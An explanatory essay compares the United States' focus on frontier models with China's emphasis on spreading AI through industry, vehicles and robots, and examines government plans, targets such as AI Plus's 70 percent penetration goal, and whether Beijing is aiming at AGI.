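# National AI strategies compared: China's emphasis on industry and self-driving vehicles, and the American emphasis on frontier models

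## The two strategies and the words used to describe them

The United States and China have the world's two largest artificial intelligence (AI) industries, and most writing about national AI strategies is about them. According to figures Foreign Affairs published in January 2026, American companies control roughly 70 percent of the world's computing power for AI and Chinese companies around 10 percent. In *Who'll Win AI Race?*, an interview in Homeland Security News Wire, the Harvard economist Jason Furman counts only two major players and says Europe's best model is not in contention.

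Commentators tend to say that the United States and China are running different races. In this account, American companies, with their government's support, are trying to build the most capable general-purpose model, while China's government and companies are trying to get AI that is cheap and good enough into factories, cars, hospitals and phones. Asia Times wrote, "America is building AI; China is deploying it." Each government also has a programme that seems to fit this description. The American AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title, and China's AI Plus initiative of August 2025 promotes the use of AI across the economy.

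Whether that sentence is true is harder to settle than it looks, partly because people use its key words loosely.

### The basic terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at a given time. Someone who asks a single chatbot to draft a letter to a landlord, fix a spreadsheet and explain a blood test is probably using a frontier model or a smaller version of one. The best known belong to OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini families. A model can stop being a frontier model within months as more capable ones are released.

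Several frontier developers say they are working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), but there is no agreement on what would count. *China is running multiple AI races*, a 2026 commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, uses the term for systems that match or exceed people at most cognitive tasks. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reserves it for AI that exceeds human cognitive skills in all domains. Software that did the work of bookkeepers, translators, paralegals and most other desk workers exactly as well as they do would meet Brookings' definition but not CSET's, because it would not exceed human skills.

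"Superintelligence" usually means AI far beyond human ability, but an American official who uses the word may now simply mean AI. Munga (2026) notes in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* that the White House has rebranded AI as "super intelligence".

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run models. When someone types a question into a chatbot on a phone, specialised chips in a data centre produce the answer. Each answer takes little compute compared with the enormous amount used to train the model. A shortage of chips therefore limits both the size of the model a developer can train and the number of customers it can serve.

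An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters (the numbers the model learned in training), so that anyone with enough compute can run and modify it. Users of a closed model send their requests to the developer's servers and pay for access. In Uganda, Munga reports, the developer of the multilingual language model Sunflower built it on Qwen 3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and later used Google's open-weight Gemma for newer work. Open weights are more common among Chinese developers and closed models among the leading American ones, though Gemma is an exception. Many writers, including Brookings, call the Chinese models "open-source", but strictly a model is open-source only if its developer also publishes the source code and information about the training data.

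*The Need for Consumer-Focused Domestic AI Diffusion* (Culbreth, 2026) uses the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's definition of diffusion, the widespread adoption of new technologies. A dentist's receptionist who uses software to transcribe phone messages is a small example. Culbreth discusses adoption at home, while Munga discusses whose models the rest of the world adopts, and a country could do well at one and badly at the other. For example, Chinese models could be popular with programmers in Nairobi while a parts supplier in Henan still keeps its records on paper.

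Embodied AI is AI that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) lists robots, drones and vehicles as the typical machines. Choyleva's *China is betting on spreading AI faster than the US can contain* gives the example of a robot on a pig farm in Hebei province that uses a camera and image recognition to find the right spot near a pig's tail, then vaccinates the pig without a needle.

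Cars are the form of embodied AI that most people will meet first, and engineers number their degrees of automation. Three of the levels matter for comparing the two countries:

- Level 2 is driver assistance under constant supervision. The car holds its lane and its distance on the motorway, and the driver has to watch the road the whole time.
- At level 3 the car drives itself in some conditions, but a driver must be ready to take over. In a slow traffic jam the driver could read email until the car asks for help.
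- Level 4 needs no driver at all within set conditions, such as one mapped part of a city. A robotaxi with an empty front seat is the usual case.

Advertisers and journalists have used "self-driving" for all three, so any count of self-driving cars depends heavily on which level somebody counted.

### The contrast at its strongest

*Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, names several serious proponents of the two-races view. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Selina Xu argue that AGI is distracting American technology firms while China puts near-term applications first. Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general, and Kevin Frazier, an editor at *Lawfare*, want the United States to move closer to the Chinese approach. Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations,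 asks whether America is pursuing the wrong goal.

The case for the Chinese strategy, combined from several advocates, runs roughly as follows. A country grows richer from a technology when people use it, and inventing it first doesn't guarantee that. Models are also becoming a commodity. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that no developer keeps the lead for long and that cheap alternatives follow close behind, so the advantage passes to whoever deploys AI best. China has the factories to deploy it in, and according to Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026), its government treats AI as infrastructure. Early productivity gains can then pay for better models and more data centres, though CSIS describes this loop as possible rather than proven. As a precedent, American Affairs points out that China became a peer competitor to the United States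 by selling good-enough products at very low prices.

The American view also has a strong form, which VandeHei (2026) sums up in *Inside China's mind on AI* as a belief that the first nation to reach true superintelligence wins everything. The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026) quotes President Trump's version, "whoever wins AI, wins." If that is right, good-enough AI is worth little by comparison, and it makes sense to put nearly everything into frontier models.

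The two strategies rest on different guesses about how much the best model is worth. In the Homeland Security News Wire interview, Furman compares the frontier developers to companies building a car that goes 300 miles an hour, then 400, then 500. Racing drivers, who stand for people in cybersecurity and some cutting-edge research, will care, but everyone else will get by with a car that does 100. Furman adds that the companies' valuations and spending look like those of firms expecting one winner to take most of the market. The comparison also fails if the fastest car can help design the next one, which is roughly what believers in superintelligence expect of AI.

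Brookings, the Stimson Center and Asia Society, along with Shanahan and Frazier, all want Washington to change course, and a contrast with a sensible, practical China helps their argument. They may well be right, but the contrast they draw is probably somewhat sharper than the facts support. Caixin's *America and China's Two-Track AI Race* (2025), a commentary from a Chinese outlet, also describes two tracks, but it sorts the countries by what each is good at (core technology for one, speed and mass implementation for the other) rather than by what each is trying to do.

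### The case that China does both

The main dissent comes from CSET, in a reply to Schmidt and Shanahan. The reply agrees that American companies concentrate too narrowly on large language models and that China is ahead in spreading AI through its society, but it rejects the inference that China has therefore set AGI aside. It argues that China is spreading AI and pursuing AGI at the same time, and that it backs several routes to AGI, including brain-inspired systems and embodied AI as well as the large models familiar in the West. Hannas and colleagues reach the same conclusion at greater length, but CSET also published their report, so it adds little independent support.

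The role of robots makes this more than a quibble. Several prominent Chinese scientists cited by CSET think embodied AI is the most likely route to an early form of AGI, because a machine that acts in the world never runs out of things to learn from. On that view, a robot in a Chinese warehouse, usually treated as evidence of diffusion, is also part of the pursuit of AGI, and an observer cannot tell from the robot alone which goal it serves. Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, which otherwise leans towards the common contrast, reports the same belief among some Chinese researchers. A Chinese policy text quoted in Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* also points this way. It encourages the exploration of pathways toward AGI and calls for general-purpose and industry models to advance in parallel.

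Choyleva takes a position between the two camps. Her claim is weaker than "America is building AI; China is deploying it", and more believable. She thinks China is betting on having the most widely deployed model rather than the smartest one, but she describes the difference as one between two "centres of gravity" and says frontier progress and diffusion reinforce each other. She also notes that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Nvidia are all racing to embed AI across the economy.

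### Four things people call a strategy

Much of the disagreement depends on what "strategy" means. JPMorganChase writes that the two governments "are making fundamentally different bets", and then lists abundant private capital as part of the American bet. But the American government doesn't own that capital, so it is unclear whose strategy this is.

Sometimes "strategy" refers to what a government writes in its plans, targets and speeches, which are easy to produce and quote. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, complains that accounts of Chinese strength often mistake ambitions for achievements, typically by reading a central policy document as though it described the country. The ideas in a government's plans also don't always originate with the government. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that Alexandr Wang, then chief executive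 of the AI company Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement the day after attending Trump's inauguration in January 2025, telling the new president that America must win "the AI War". Six months later Washington had a plan with "Winning the Race" in the title. This doesn't prove that the advertisement influenced the plan, but it makes it harder to treat the plan as purely the government's view.

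A government's spending can differ considerably from its written strategy. CSIS notes that most competition for industrial support in China takes place at the local level, so a given subsidy may reflect a city government's hopes for a robot factory more than Beijing's plan.

Companies make their own choices, which may not fit the label given to their country's strategy. Brookings says Chinese companies talk less about AGI, but it notes large exceptions in the founder of DeepSeek and the chief executive of Alibaba, who lead two of the country's most important AI developers.

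Some of what looks like strategy is the result of constraints. The United States has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China since 2022, according to The Straits Times. A laboratory that can't buy enough chips will work on efficiency and cheap applications, whatever its founder would prefer. Constraint and choice are also hard to separate. Brookings attributes China's approach partly to necessity and partly to policy, and reports that after Washington relaxed its rules on one advanced Nvidia chip, the H200, Beijing limited imports of it to protect the domestic chip industry. Outside the chip trade, VandeHei links Chinese enthusiasm for robots to an ageing population and describes electricity as the biggest bottleneck on America's build-out.

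Counting the robots on Chinese assembly lines doesn't explain why they are there. A robot may have been installed because a five-year plan made embodied AI a target industry, because the city paid part of the price, or because the owner couldn't find workers. Or the firm that wrote its software may have gone into robotics because it lacked the chips to train a frontier model.

### What the evidence has to answer

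The contrast could hold for the plans but not the companies, or for spending but not actual use, so each sense of "strategy" needs to be checked separately. CSIS thinks the framing captures a real difference in direction but obscures how well either country can spread the technology in practice.

If the difference between the two strategies is real, China's may be a choice or a response to limited access to chips. This matters because a forced strategy should end when the constraint does. If Chinese developers could buy every chip they wanted, we could see whether they switched to building enormous frontier models or kept focusing on low-cost applications out of conviction. The H200 episode didn't test this, because Beijing's import limits kept developers from showing what they would have done. With no direct test, the evidence has to come from what founders say their goals are and how they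 use the chips they have.

The strategies also have implications for when, if ever, each country will have advanced AI, though "have" is ambiguous. A company might have an AGI on its own servers years before the surrounding economy makes much use of it, so one country could be first to build AGI and the other first to use it widely. Diffusion could also either speed up or slow down progress at the frontier. Wide use brings in revenue and data, and if the Chinese scientists are right about embodiment, robots may themselves lead to general intelligence. But chips that are busy answering factories' queries can't be used to train the next model, which is a real drawback for a country short of chips.

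## What the governments' plans say

The contrast between the two strategies is only partial in official plans, where it should be clearest because governments can state any priorities they like. China's recent plans give much more room to applications than to frontier models, but they all also call for research, better models and better chips. The American documents of 2025 and 2026 contain a good deal about adoption.

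### China's plans from 2017 to 2026

China's State Council, the executive branch of the central government, issued its New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017, more than five years before ChatGPT. The plan, translated in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), sets goals for three dates. China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs in basic theory and lead the world in some technologies by 2025, and become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. The core AI industry was to pass 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030. Related industries were to pass 10 trillion yuan by 2030.

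Much of the 2017 plan is about research, although commentators later described China as caring mainly about applications. The State Council admitted that China lacked "major original results" in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. It ordered a scientific mega-project on basic theory and shared technologies, with other national research programmes arranged around it. The research directions included brain-inspired intelligence and swarm intelligence (many simple agents solving a problem together).

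China's AI Plus opinions of August 2025, *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (State Council, 2025), divide the programme into six areas: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. The proposals range from farm drones and virtual teachers to companionship for the elderly and software for public tenders. The plan calls for the "penetration rate" of new-generation smart terminals and intelligent agents to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Terminals are devices such as phones and cars, and agents are software that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The plan sets no numerical target for 2035, but says China should have fully entered the stage of an intelligent economy and smart society by then.

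The first of eight supporting measures, later in the document, covers models. The State Council asks for basic theoretical research, "multi-path technology exploration", new model architectures and more efficient training. In another measure, it asks for breakthroughs in AI chips and very large computing clusters. Science is the first of the six application areas, and the State Council wants AI to speed up major discoveries. Research appears throughout the document, but the State Council sets a percentage target and a date only for the applications.

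The numbers multiply one level down. In January 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and seven other central bodies published a plan for factories. China's MIIT (2026), in *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, set these targets for 2027:

- three to five general-purpose large models in deep use in manufacturing
- 1,000 high-level industrial agents
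- 100 high-quality industrial datasets
- 500 typical application scenarios
- 1,000 benchmark enterprises, plus two or three companies with global influence over their industry's ecosystem

An appendix covers details as specific as yarn tension in textile mills and the strength of cement clinker. Despite this focus on industry, the ministries also included frontier research. They want high-end chips for training models, and new laboratories to work on brain-inspired intelligence and world models, which predict how their surroundings will change. The targets mostly measure output rather than use, so a ministry could announce a thousand industrial agents before most factories had installed any.

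The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, is the highest-ranking of the recent documents. The National People's Congress adopted it in March 2026, according to the defence publisher Janes. DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) notes that it is the first five-year plan since the current kind of AI became popular and since the United States and its partners restricted chip exports. In the English version, EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, a chapter on computing power, algorithms and data comes before the one on AI Plus. The earlier chapter calls for breakthroughs in fundamental theory and appears to contain the passage on AGI and general-purpose models that Qian quotes. The key phrase in this translation is "actively exploring pathways towards general AI", while the state news agency's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (Xinhua, 2026)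 translated the same line of the draft as "explore development paths of artificial general intelligence". The significance of such a short phrase is disputed.

A box on brain science in the same plan also mentions building a "brain-inspired general intelligence system". The plan is more cautious about very large computing clusters, for which it promises only feasibility studies.

Between 2017 and 2026, China changed what its AI targets measure. The 2017 plan set targets for the size of the industry and China's place in the world, the AI Plus opinions set them for how widely the technology is used, and the manufacturing opinions set them for the number of agents and datasets. This supports the view that Beijing's emphasis has moved towards diffusion, but it doesn't show that Beijing has given up on the 2017 goals, which run to 2030.

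### The American documents

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) seems to treat AI as a race between countries. It opens with a statement by President Trump calling for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". According to Ford's *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), the plan's three pillars (innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security) are all meant to secure American supremacy over China.

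Katten's *White House Reveals AI Action Plan*, a law firm's summary, reports that the American plan contains more than 90 federal policy actions. For frontier models, the government's role is mainly to remove obstacles to development, and the plan follows a January 2025 executive order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. The infrastructure pillar is largely about building data centres, chip plants and their power supply faster. The Commerce and State Departments are to work with industry to export American AI.

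The plan also covers adoption. Hujber, writing for the American non-profit SSTI, lists actions on AI literacy, retraining and manufacturing, and a proposed research hub to study AI's effects on the labour market. According to the plan, slow uptake in large, established organisations is more of a bottleneck than any shortage of models, a view that would also fit in AI Plus.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) goes further in this direction. It lists adoption first among its four pillars, ahead of adaptation, assurance and accountability. Trump complains in it that earlier administrations' bureaucracy slowed the spread of AI among soldiers and intelligence officers. He orders the Department of War (the renamed Defense Department) and the intelligence agencies to change their purchasing rules so that they can quickly adopt "the most advanced AI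 models from multiple vendors". The aim is to close the gap between the AI that the public can use and the AI available to national-security staff.

The memorandum is a policy for spreading the use of frontier models. When an intelligence analyst gets access to the latest model under it, the government is both emphasizing frontier models and putting AI to practical use, the two priorities that are supposed to separate the American strategy from the Chinese one.

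The memorandum also orders measures to protect and support frontier AI development. Officials must draw up a roadmap for secure AI computing facilities, including a test range, and form partnerships that help companies guard their models against theft and "malicious distillation attacks", in which a rival trains its own model on another model's outputs. The Energy Department is to develop national-security uses of AI through the Genesis Mission, its programme for applying AI to scientific research. The science area of AI Plus is an obvious counterpart to the Genesis Mission.

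The memorandum gives named officials 90 or 120 days to produce a particular roadmap, strategy or rule, but it sets no penetration rates. Trump signed it on 5 June, according to CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, so those deadlines fell on 3 September and 3 October 2026. Outsiders can ask whether a roadmap exists, though some of the answers will be secret because the memorandum also calls for a classified annex. Much of the memorandum depends on money that Congress may not have provided. Several orders, including the one for computing facilities, apply only "subject to the availability of appropriations".

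The White House Accord of September 2026 has less force than either document because it is voluntary. A company that stops following it breaks a commitment but does not disobey an order, unlike an agency that ignores a presidential memorandum.

### How a Chinese plan is carried out

In China, the rank of the body that issues a document largely determines who has to respond to it. The Communist Party's Central Committee makes recommendations for each five-year plan, and the National People's Congress adopts the final plan. The State Council addresses its opinions to every provincial government and ministry. Ministries then write more detailed documents to implement them, and provinces must submit their own development plans to the central government, which checks that they fit the national plan.

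Five months after China's 2017 AI plan came out, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) published a three-year action plan with what DigiChina's *Translation* calls "concrete metrics". *China's AI Ambitions*, by the European Chamber, which represents European business in China, says that State Council papers have traditionally mobilised local governments and private companies quickly, but that a plan at the top doesn't guarantee success.

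An imaginary valve factory in Hunan that wants software to spot cracks in castings would get no money from the AI Plus opinions. But the manufacturing opinions encourage local governments to hand out "compute vouchers" and "model vouchers", which reduce what a firm pays for computing power or the use of a model. The factory's city might offer such a voucher, and an AI company in a nearby industrial park might use state investment to develop the software. If the system works, officials might put the factory forward as one of the 500 application scenarios, and other cities would copy it. The 2017 plan explicitly describes this last step, telling departments and localities to run trials, then summarise and spread whatever others can replicate.

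*Full Stack* (2025), a study of China's AI industrial policy by the American research organisation RAND, describes these tools layer by layer, from chips to robots. State-led funds, including an $8.2 billion fund for AI start-ups, invest in models and applications. A National Integrated Computing Network is meant to pool the capacity of public and private data centres. Local governments from Shanghai to Shenzhen have set up AI laboratories and pilot zones, where cities try out products and rules before wider use. Some tools, such as the pilot zones for autonomous vehicles, serve a single industry, while others, such as compute vouchers, cover every layer.

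RAND expects all this to speed up Chinese progress, but it credits most of the growth so far to innovation at private technology companies. It also finds waste, particularly in the way AI chips reach companies. Some waste is probably unavoidable when every province receives the same instruction, because many of them will back the same kind of firm. CSIS has noted how much of the competition for industrial support is local. The central government is aware of the problem, and the manufacturing opinions warn against "rat race" competition, while the Five-Year Plan warns against low-efficiency investment. RAND published its study in June 2025, two months before AI Plus, so its judgement covers the earlier policies and not the 70 percent target.

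China's Five-Year Plan appears to give provincial officials a firmer obligation to meet targets such as forest coverage than to spread AI agents. The plan has 20 headline indicators, each labelled either "binding" or "anticipatory". Eight are binding, including forest coverage, grain capacity and the share of energy that doesn't come from fossil fuels, and the government will divide up and assign responsibility for meeting them. The three innovation indicators (research spending, patents and the digital economy's share of output) are all anticipatory, and for industrial development generally the government promises only to create favourable conditions. No AI penetration rate appears among the 20 indicators or in the chapter on AI Plus.

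### What 70 percent could mean

In AI Plus, the State Council sets a target of more than 70 percent for smart terminals and agents, but doesn't define what the percentage measures. Elsewhere in the opinions, it lists examples of smart terminals: intelligent connected vehicles, AI phones and computers, robots, smart home devices and wearables. A delivery van and a smartwatch could therefore both count toward the same target as agents, which are software.

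A hypothetical town with 1,000 adults, each with one phone, and 100 employers can show how much this matters. All the numbers below are invented.

| What officials count | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New phones sold this year that can run AI | 240 of 300 | 80% |
| Adults who own at least one AI device of any kind | 750 of 1,000 | 75% |
| Phones in use that can run AI | 400 of 1,000 | 40% |
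| Adults who gave an agent a task in the past week | 250 of 1,000 | 25% |
| Employers that use an agent regularly | 12 of 100 | 12% |

The town has met the target on the first two counts and missed it badly on the others. Officials could also combine devices and agents in different ways. If a resident needs only one of them to count, the town meets the target, because 75 percent of residents own a device. If a resident needs both, the result is at most 25 percent. Officials could also interpret "new generation" differently. A generous official might include any phone with a voice assistant, and a strict one only phones that run a language model themselves.

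A manufacturer's sales figures would support the first row, and they are also the easiest to collect. But people who want to know whether AI is changing the economy would care most about the last row, where the town does worst. We would learn little from a national announcement in 2027 that penetration had passed 70 percent unless it included how penetration was counted.

The State Council may have had innocent reasons for leaving the definition out. It was writing for every ministry and province, and a farming county needs a different measure from Shenzhen. Lower levels of government normally work out the measures, and the manufacturing opinions do call for a system of metrics to monitor and evaluate applications. Setting the target before the measure is still odd, because whoever designs the measure will already know what result it has to produce. A vague target also suits local officials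 who want to report success, though nothing in the documents suggests that the State Council left it vague for that purpose.

A summary on the news aggregator Particle.news, *China Elevates 'AI Plus' in Five-Year Plan*, gives Beijing's goal as integrating AI into "90% of the economy by 2030". But the figure in the AI Plus opinions is for devices and agents. Nine in ten people could own a phone with AI without AI doing useful work in 90% of the economy.

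Something similar may have happened to the older targets. RAND gives China's 2030 goals as a $100 billion AI industry and more than $1 trillion of additional value in other industries. These look like the 2017 plan's figures converted into dollars and rounded down, but the plan's larger figure is for the scale of related industries. A carmaker's entire sales might count towards that figure, while the value that AI adds to its cars would be far smaller.

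### The tools each government has

Despite their different slogans, the two governments share several policy tools. Both buy AI for their own use, train workers and plan large computing facilities. Both also want foreigners to adopt their technology. The Chinese ministries promise AI products customised for other countries and offer support to companies that expand abroad. The American export programme has the same aim.

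China's government has more direct influence over its economy than the American government does. It invests through state funds and can ask state-owned companies to adopt AI first. The body that supervises the largest of these companies is one of the eight that issued the manufacturing opinions, which encourage such companies to provide large-scale settings for trying out AI. An American president has no equivalent powers. He can order the Department of War to buy the newest models within months, but he can't order a hospital chain to use them. This may explain why American adoption policy is most specific inside the government, where it names officials and sets deadlines, while outside the government it mostly offers encouragement and reduces obstacles.

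The US government's strongest tools are clearing obstacles for private developers, using export controls to limit what China buys, and choosing which companies get federal contracts. The June 2026 memorandum directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. One of these policies requires that no supplier be able to switch off or secretly alter an AI system the military depends on. The threat of losing contracts could matter a great deal to a frontier developer, although the memorandum doesn't tell developers what to build.

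Public money is a poor guide to the size of either country's effort. RAND compares Chinese investment with OpenAI's Stargate project, a private plan to invest $100 billion to $500 billion in data centres. Even the lower figure is about twelve times the Chinese start-up fund. The difference doesn't show that the American government has the more ambitious plan, because most of the American effort is private and government documents barely describe it.

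### What a plan is evidence of

Government plans are good evidence of priorities, especially when the same item appears in several of them. Chinese documents from 2017, 2025 and 2026 all call for better AI chips, which suggests that the weakness the State Council admitted in 2017 persists. Such admissions are probably among the most reliable statements in any plan, because governments have little reason to invent a weakness.

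Plans also show what officials and companies are now allowed to do. The AI Plus opinions call for more tolerance of trial and error in applications. A mayor who backs a failed robotics project can point to that line, which may help him as much as a subsidy would. Plans also give some idea of where money will go. Under the Five-Year Plan, central government funds are to go first to the major projects it identifies, which also get quicker approval and priority for land. These provisions don't show how much money will arrive or whether anyone will spend it well.

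The plans are much weaker evidence of achievement, partly because governments assess their own results. The opening chapter of China's new Five-Year Plan says the main objectives of the previous one were "accomplished with success". Targets can also be vague. The 2017 plan called for "some" technologies and applications to reach a world-leading level by 2025. That goal was almost impossible to miss, because a single world-leading product in each category might satisfy it.

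As with the robots on assembly lines, reaching a target doesn't show what caused it. For example, seven in ten Chinese adults might own an AI phone in 2027 only because manufacturers had stopped selling other phones.

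## Who is aiming at general intelligence

The heads of several Chinese AI companies say openly that they want to build AGI, and American companies are just as open about the goal. It is less clear whether the Chinese government wants AGI, and specialists who read the same Chinese documents have reached opposite conclusions. American officials talk about AGI more than Chinese officials do, though often as something China must not get first.

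### Two readings of Beijing

In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a US House committee in April that the goal of Chinese policymakers is "not to achieve AGI". He thinks they want a general-purpose technology that will speed up manufacturing, health care, research and much else. Chan also wrote the Brookings commentary on China's multiple AI races, so the two sources count as one opinion.

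Chan (2026) relies mostly on what official texts leave out. In *Does China care about AGI?*, an issue of his newsletter High Capacity, he found a single passing mention of general AI in the 2017 plan and no direct reference to it in the AI Plus opinions. He thinks Beijing treats AI much as it treated the internet, a technology that nobody "won". In 2015 the government launched an "Internet Plus" initiative to spread the internet through the economy. According to The Wire China, most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent and think today's methods are a promising step but probably won't be enough.

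Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, takes the opposite view. His article for the Jamestown Foundation in Washington calls AGI a "top-priority project" of the Communist Party's technology planners. He sees frontier research and diffusion as parts of a single state project, in which wide use brings growth and political legitimacy, and frontier breakthroughs give China a general intelligence under its own control. If he is right, the factories and clinics in AI Plus are not evidence against an AGI programme, because they are part of the same project.

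The argument needs texts that show the AGI half, and the ones Johnson cites vary a good deal.

| Passage Johnson relies on | Does it name general AI? |
|---|---|
| State Council plan, 2017: research on "data-driven" general AI models and theory | Yes, in one line |
| Xi to the Politburo, 2018: scientists should enter AI's uncharted zones | No |
| Beijing city measures, 2023: explore new paths toward AGI | Yes |
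| Shanghai notice, April 2025: embodied, brain-inspired and other subfields | Yes |
| Xi to the Politburo, April 2025: win the advantage in AI | No |
| Industry ministry meeting, June 2025: coordinate general and industry-specific large models | No, only general models |
| AI Plus opinions, August 2025: agents and smart terminals across the economy | No |

The term "AGI" appears mostly in city documents, and Johnson relies on inference for the national ones. He concedes that Xi didn't use the term in 2018 but says the speech "presupposed AGI ambitions". He also concludes from the emphasis on agents in AI Plus that the State Council had in effect made "applied AGI" a national benchmark. But an agent that books train tickets would presumably count towards the State Council's target, and nobody would call it AGI. Johnson also cites a speech by Alibaba's chief executive as a sign of what the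 Party-state believes, but a company's presentation is weak evidence of that.

Johnson leaves out what may be the best evidence for his case. In spring 2023 the Politburo, the small group at the top of the Communist Party, stressed the development of general AI. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate between a believer and a sceptic, describes this as the first time China's top leaders used the term. The Five-Year Plan's line about general AI would also help Johnson, but the plan came out after his article. The line weakens Chan's argument, which depends on official silence about general AI, though the plan came out after his newsletter too. In April Chan cited the new plan for its support of robots and chips, and kept his conclusion.

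Chan and Johnson disagree less than their headlines suggest. Chan himself lists state-run AGI laboratories in Beijing and Chongqing and a new centre at a university in Hefei. The Beijing laboratory opened in 2020 with backing from the city and the science ministry. The Chinese state clearly pays for some AGI research, so the dispute is about how much the leadership cares about it. Johnson's texts don't show that AGI is a top priority.

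### What the Chinese term means

Much of the answer depends on how one translates *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the usual Chinese term for AGI. *Tongyong* can mean "general" or "general-purpose", so an accurate translation could refer either to the AGI that American laboratories talk about or to software that handles many kinds of task, as chatbots already do.

A couple of months after the 2023 Politburo meeting, the Party's newspaper, *People's Daily*, published an article that contrasted general AI with specialised AI built for particular tasks. Chan and ChinaTalk's sceptic both cite it as evidence that the leaders meant something modest by general AI. But the passage Chan quotes equates general AI with "strong AI" and describes a system that draws inferences as a person does and solves unfamiliar problems creatively. That is well short of superintelligence, but more than a chatbot that can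 read both text and pictures.

William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of CSET reject the translation objection altogether. They say a colleague of the AGI advocate Ben Goertzel proposed the Chinese term for the concept Goertzel called AGI. They also say that the thousands of Chinese AI documents their team has studied use the Chinese and English terms interchangeably and often put "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese. Xinhua's choice of "artificial general intelligence" for the line in the draft Five-Year Plan supports them. CSET's own translators have been less consistent. *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, published by CSET, uses the weaker phrase for an interview with Song-Chun Zhu, who founded the Beijing laboratory and wants China to try several routes besides large language models.

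People can also use the two terms interchangeably because they use both loosely. In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian examined "Way to AGI", a Chinese community site that has had more than 2 million visitors. She found two articles about AGI as a concept among hundreds of documents on tools, chips and ways to make money. A bar in Shanghai is also called "AGI Bar".

Funding is a better guide to the government's aims than its use of the term AGI. After the 2023 meeting, ChinaTalk reports, the industry ministry made AGI a focus of a funding round, alongside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. The projects were to set up data centres with 1,024 graphics chips by 2025, when American companies were building clusters of 100,000. At that scale, the ministry was not funding an attempt to reach AGI first, whatever it meant by the term.

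### Xi's audiences

In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China's AI development should be "strongly oriented toward applications", in CSET's translation of Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). Xinhua's own English version, *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025), uses similar wording, "prioritize application-oriented development".

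In the same speech, though, Xi said that China needed breakthroughs in basic theory, methods and tools to "win superiority" in AI, and that it had to master high-end chips. The summary of the speech doesn't mention AGI. A contributor to DigiChina concluded that Beijing thinks it can win by adoption, while Johnson saw a tacit endorsement of AGI. Xinhua's *Xi inspects Shanghai large-model incubator, underscoring China's AI ambitions* (2025) reports that four days after the speech, Xi visited a centre in Shanghai that houses more than 100 companies working on large models. The visit is consistent with wanting either AGI or better factory software.

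Xi's fullest public statement on AI is his keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 (Xi, 2026, *Full text*). He compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, encouraged open source, and called for AI to be "a trusted tool for humanity". He didn't mention AGI or superintelligence, but he asked how people should get along with "thinking machines" and wanted measures to "forestall loss of control".

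Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing for DigiChina, calls this Xi's first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI. It could mean that he takes very capable AI seriously, since few people worry about losing control of narrow tools such as weather-forecasting systems. But Arcesati cautions that "control" in Chinese policy may refer to politics, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology, and she finds it unclear whether China's leaders share the worries of AI safety researchers abroad.

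Xi was speaking to foreign governments as well as his own country. He promoted a new international AI organisation based in Shanghai and offered developing countries 5,000 places on training programmes. In *Kimi and Xi*, a ChinaTalk discussion by Zhang, Zakaria and colleagues, the host Jordan Schneider compared the speech to Xi's 2017 Davos address, which also promised openness. Schneider recalled that China began a campaign of economic coercion against South Korea within weeks of that address. Announcing in Shanghai that China meant to beat the United States to AGI would have spoiled the occasion, so Xi's silence about such a goal is weak evidence of whether China has it. His words to the Politburo are better evidence, because he was instructing officials, but the public has only a summary of them.

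### What Chinese developers say they want

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview, "Our destination is AGI." He used the English letters, so the meaning doesn't depend on how a Chinese term is translated. Yang Zhilin says he named his company Moonshot because reaching AGI was a moonshot. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), says the company's original purpose was to explore what AGI ultimately is, and its founder, Tang Jie, has described research on superintelligence.

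Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has probably made the strongest claims about artificial general intelligence (AGI). In a presentation in autumn 2025, he defined AGI as a system with human-level general cognitive abilities and said the industry now regarded it as a certainty. He said AGI would be followed by a superintelligence that could improve itself.

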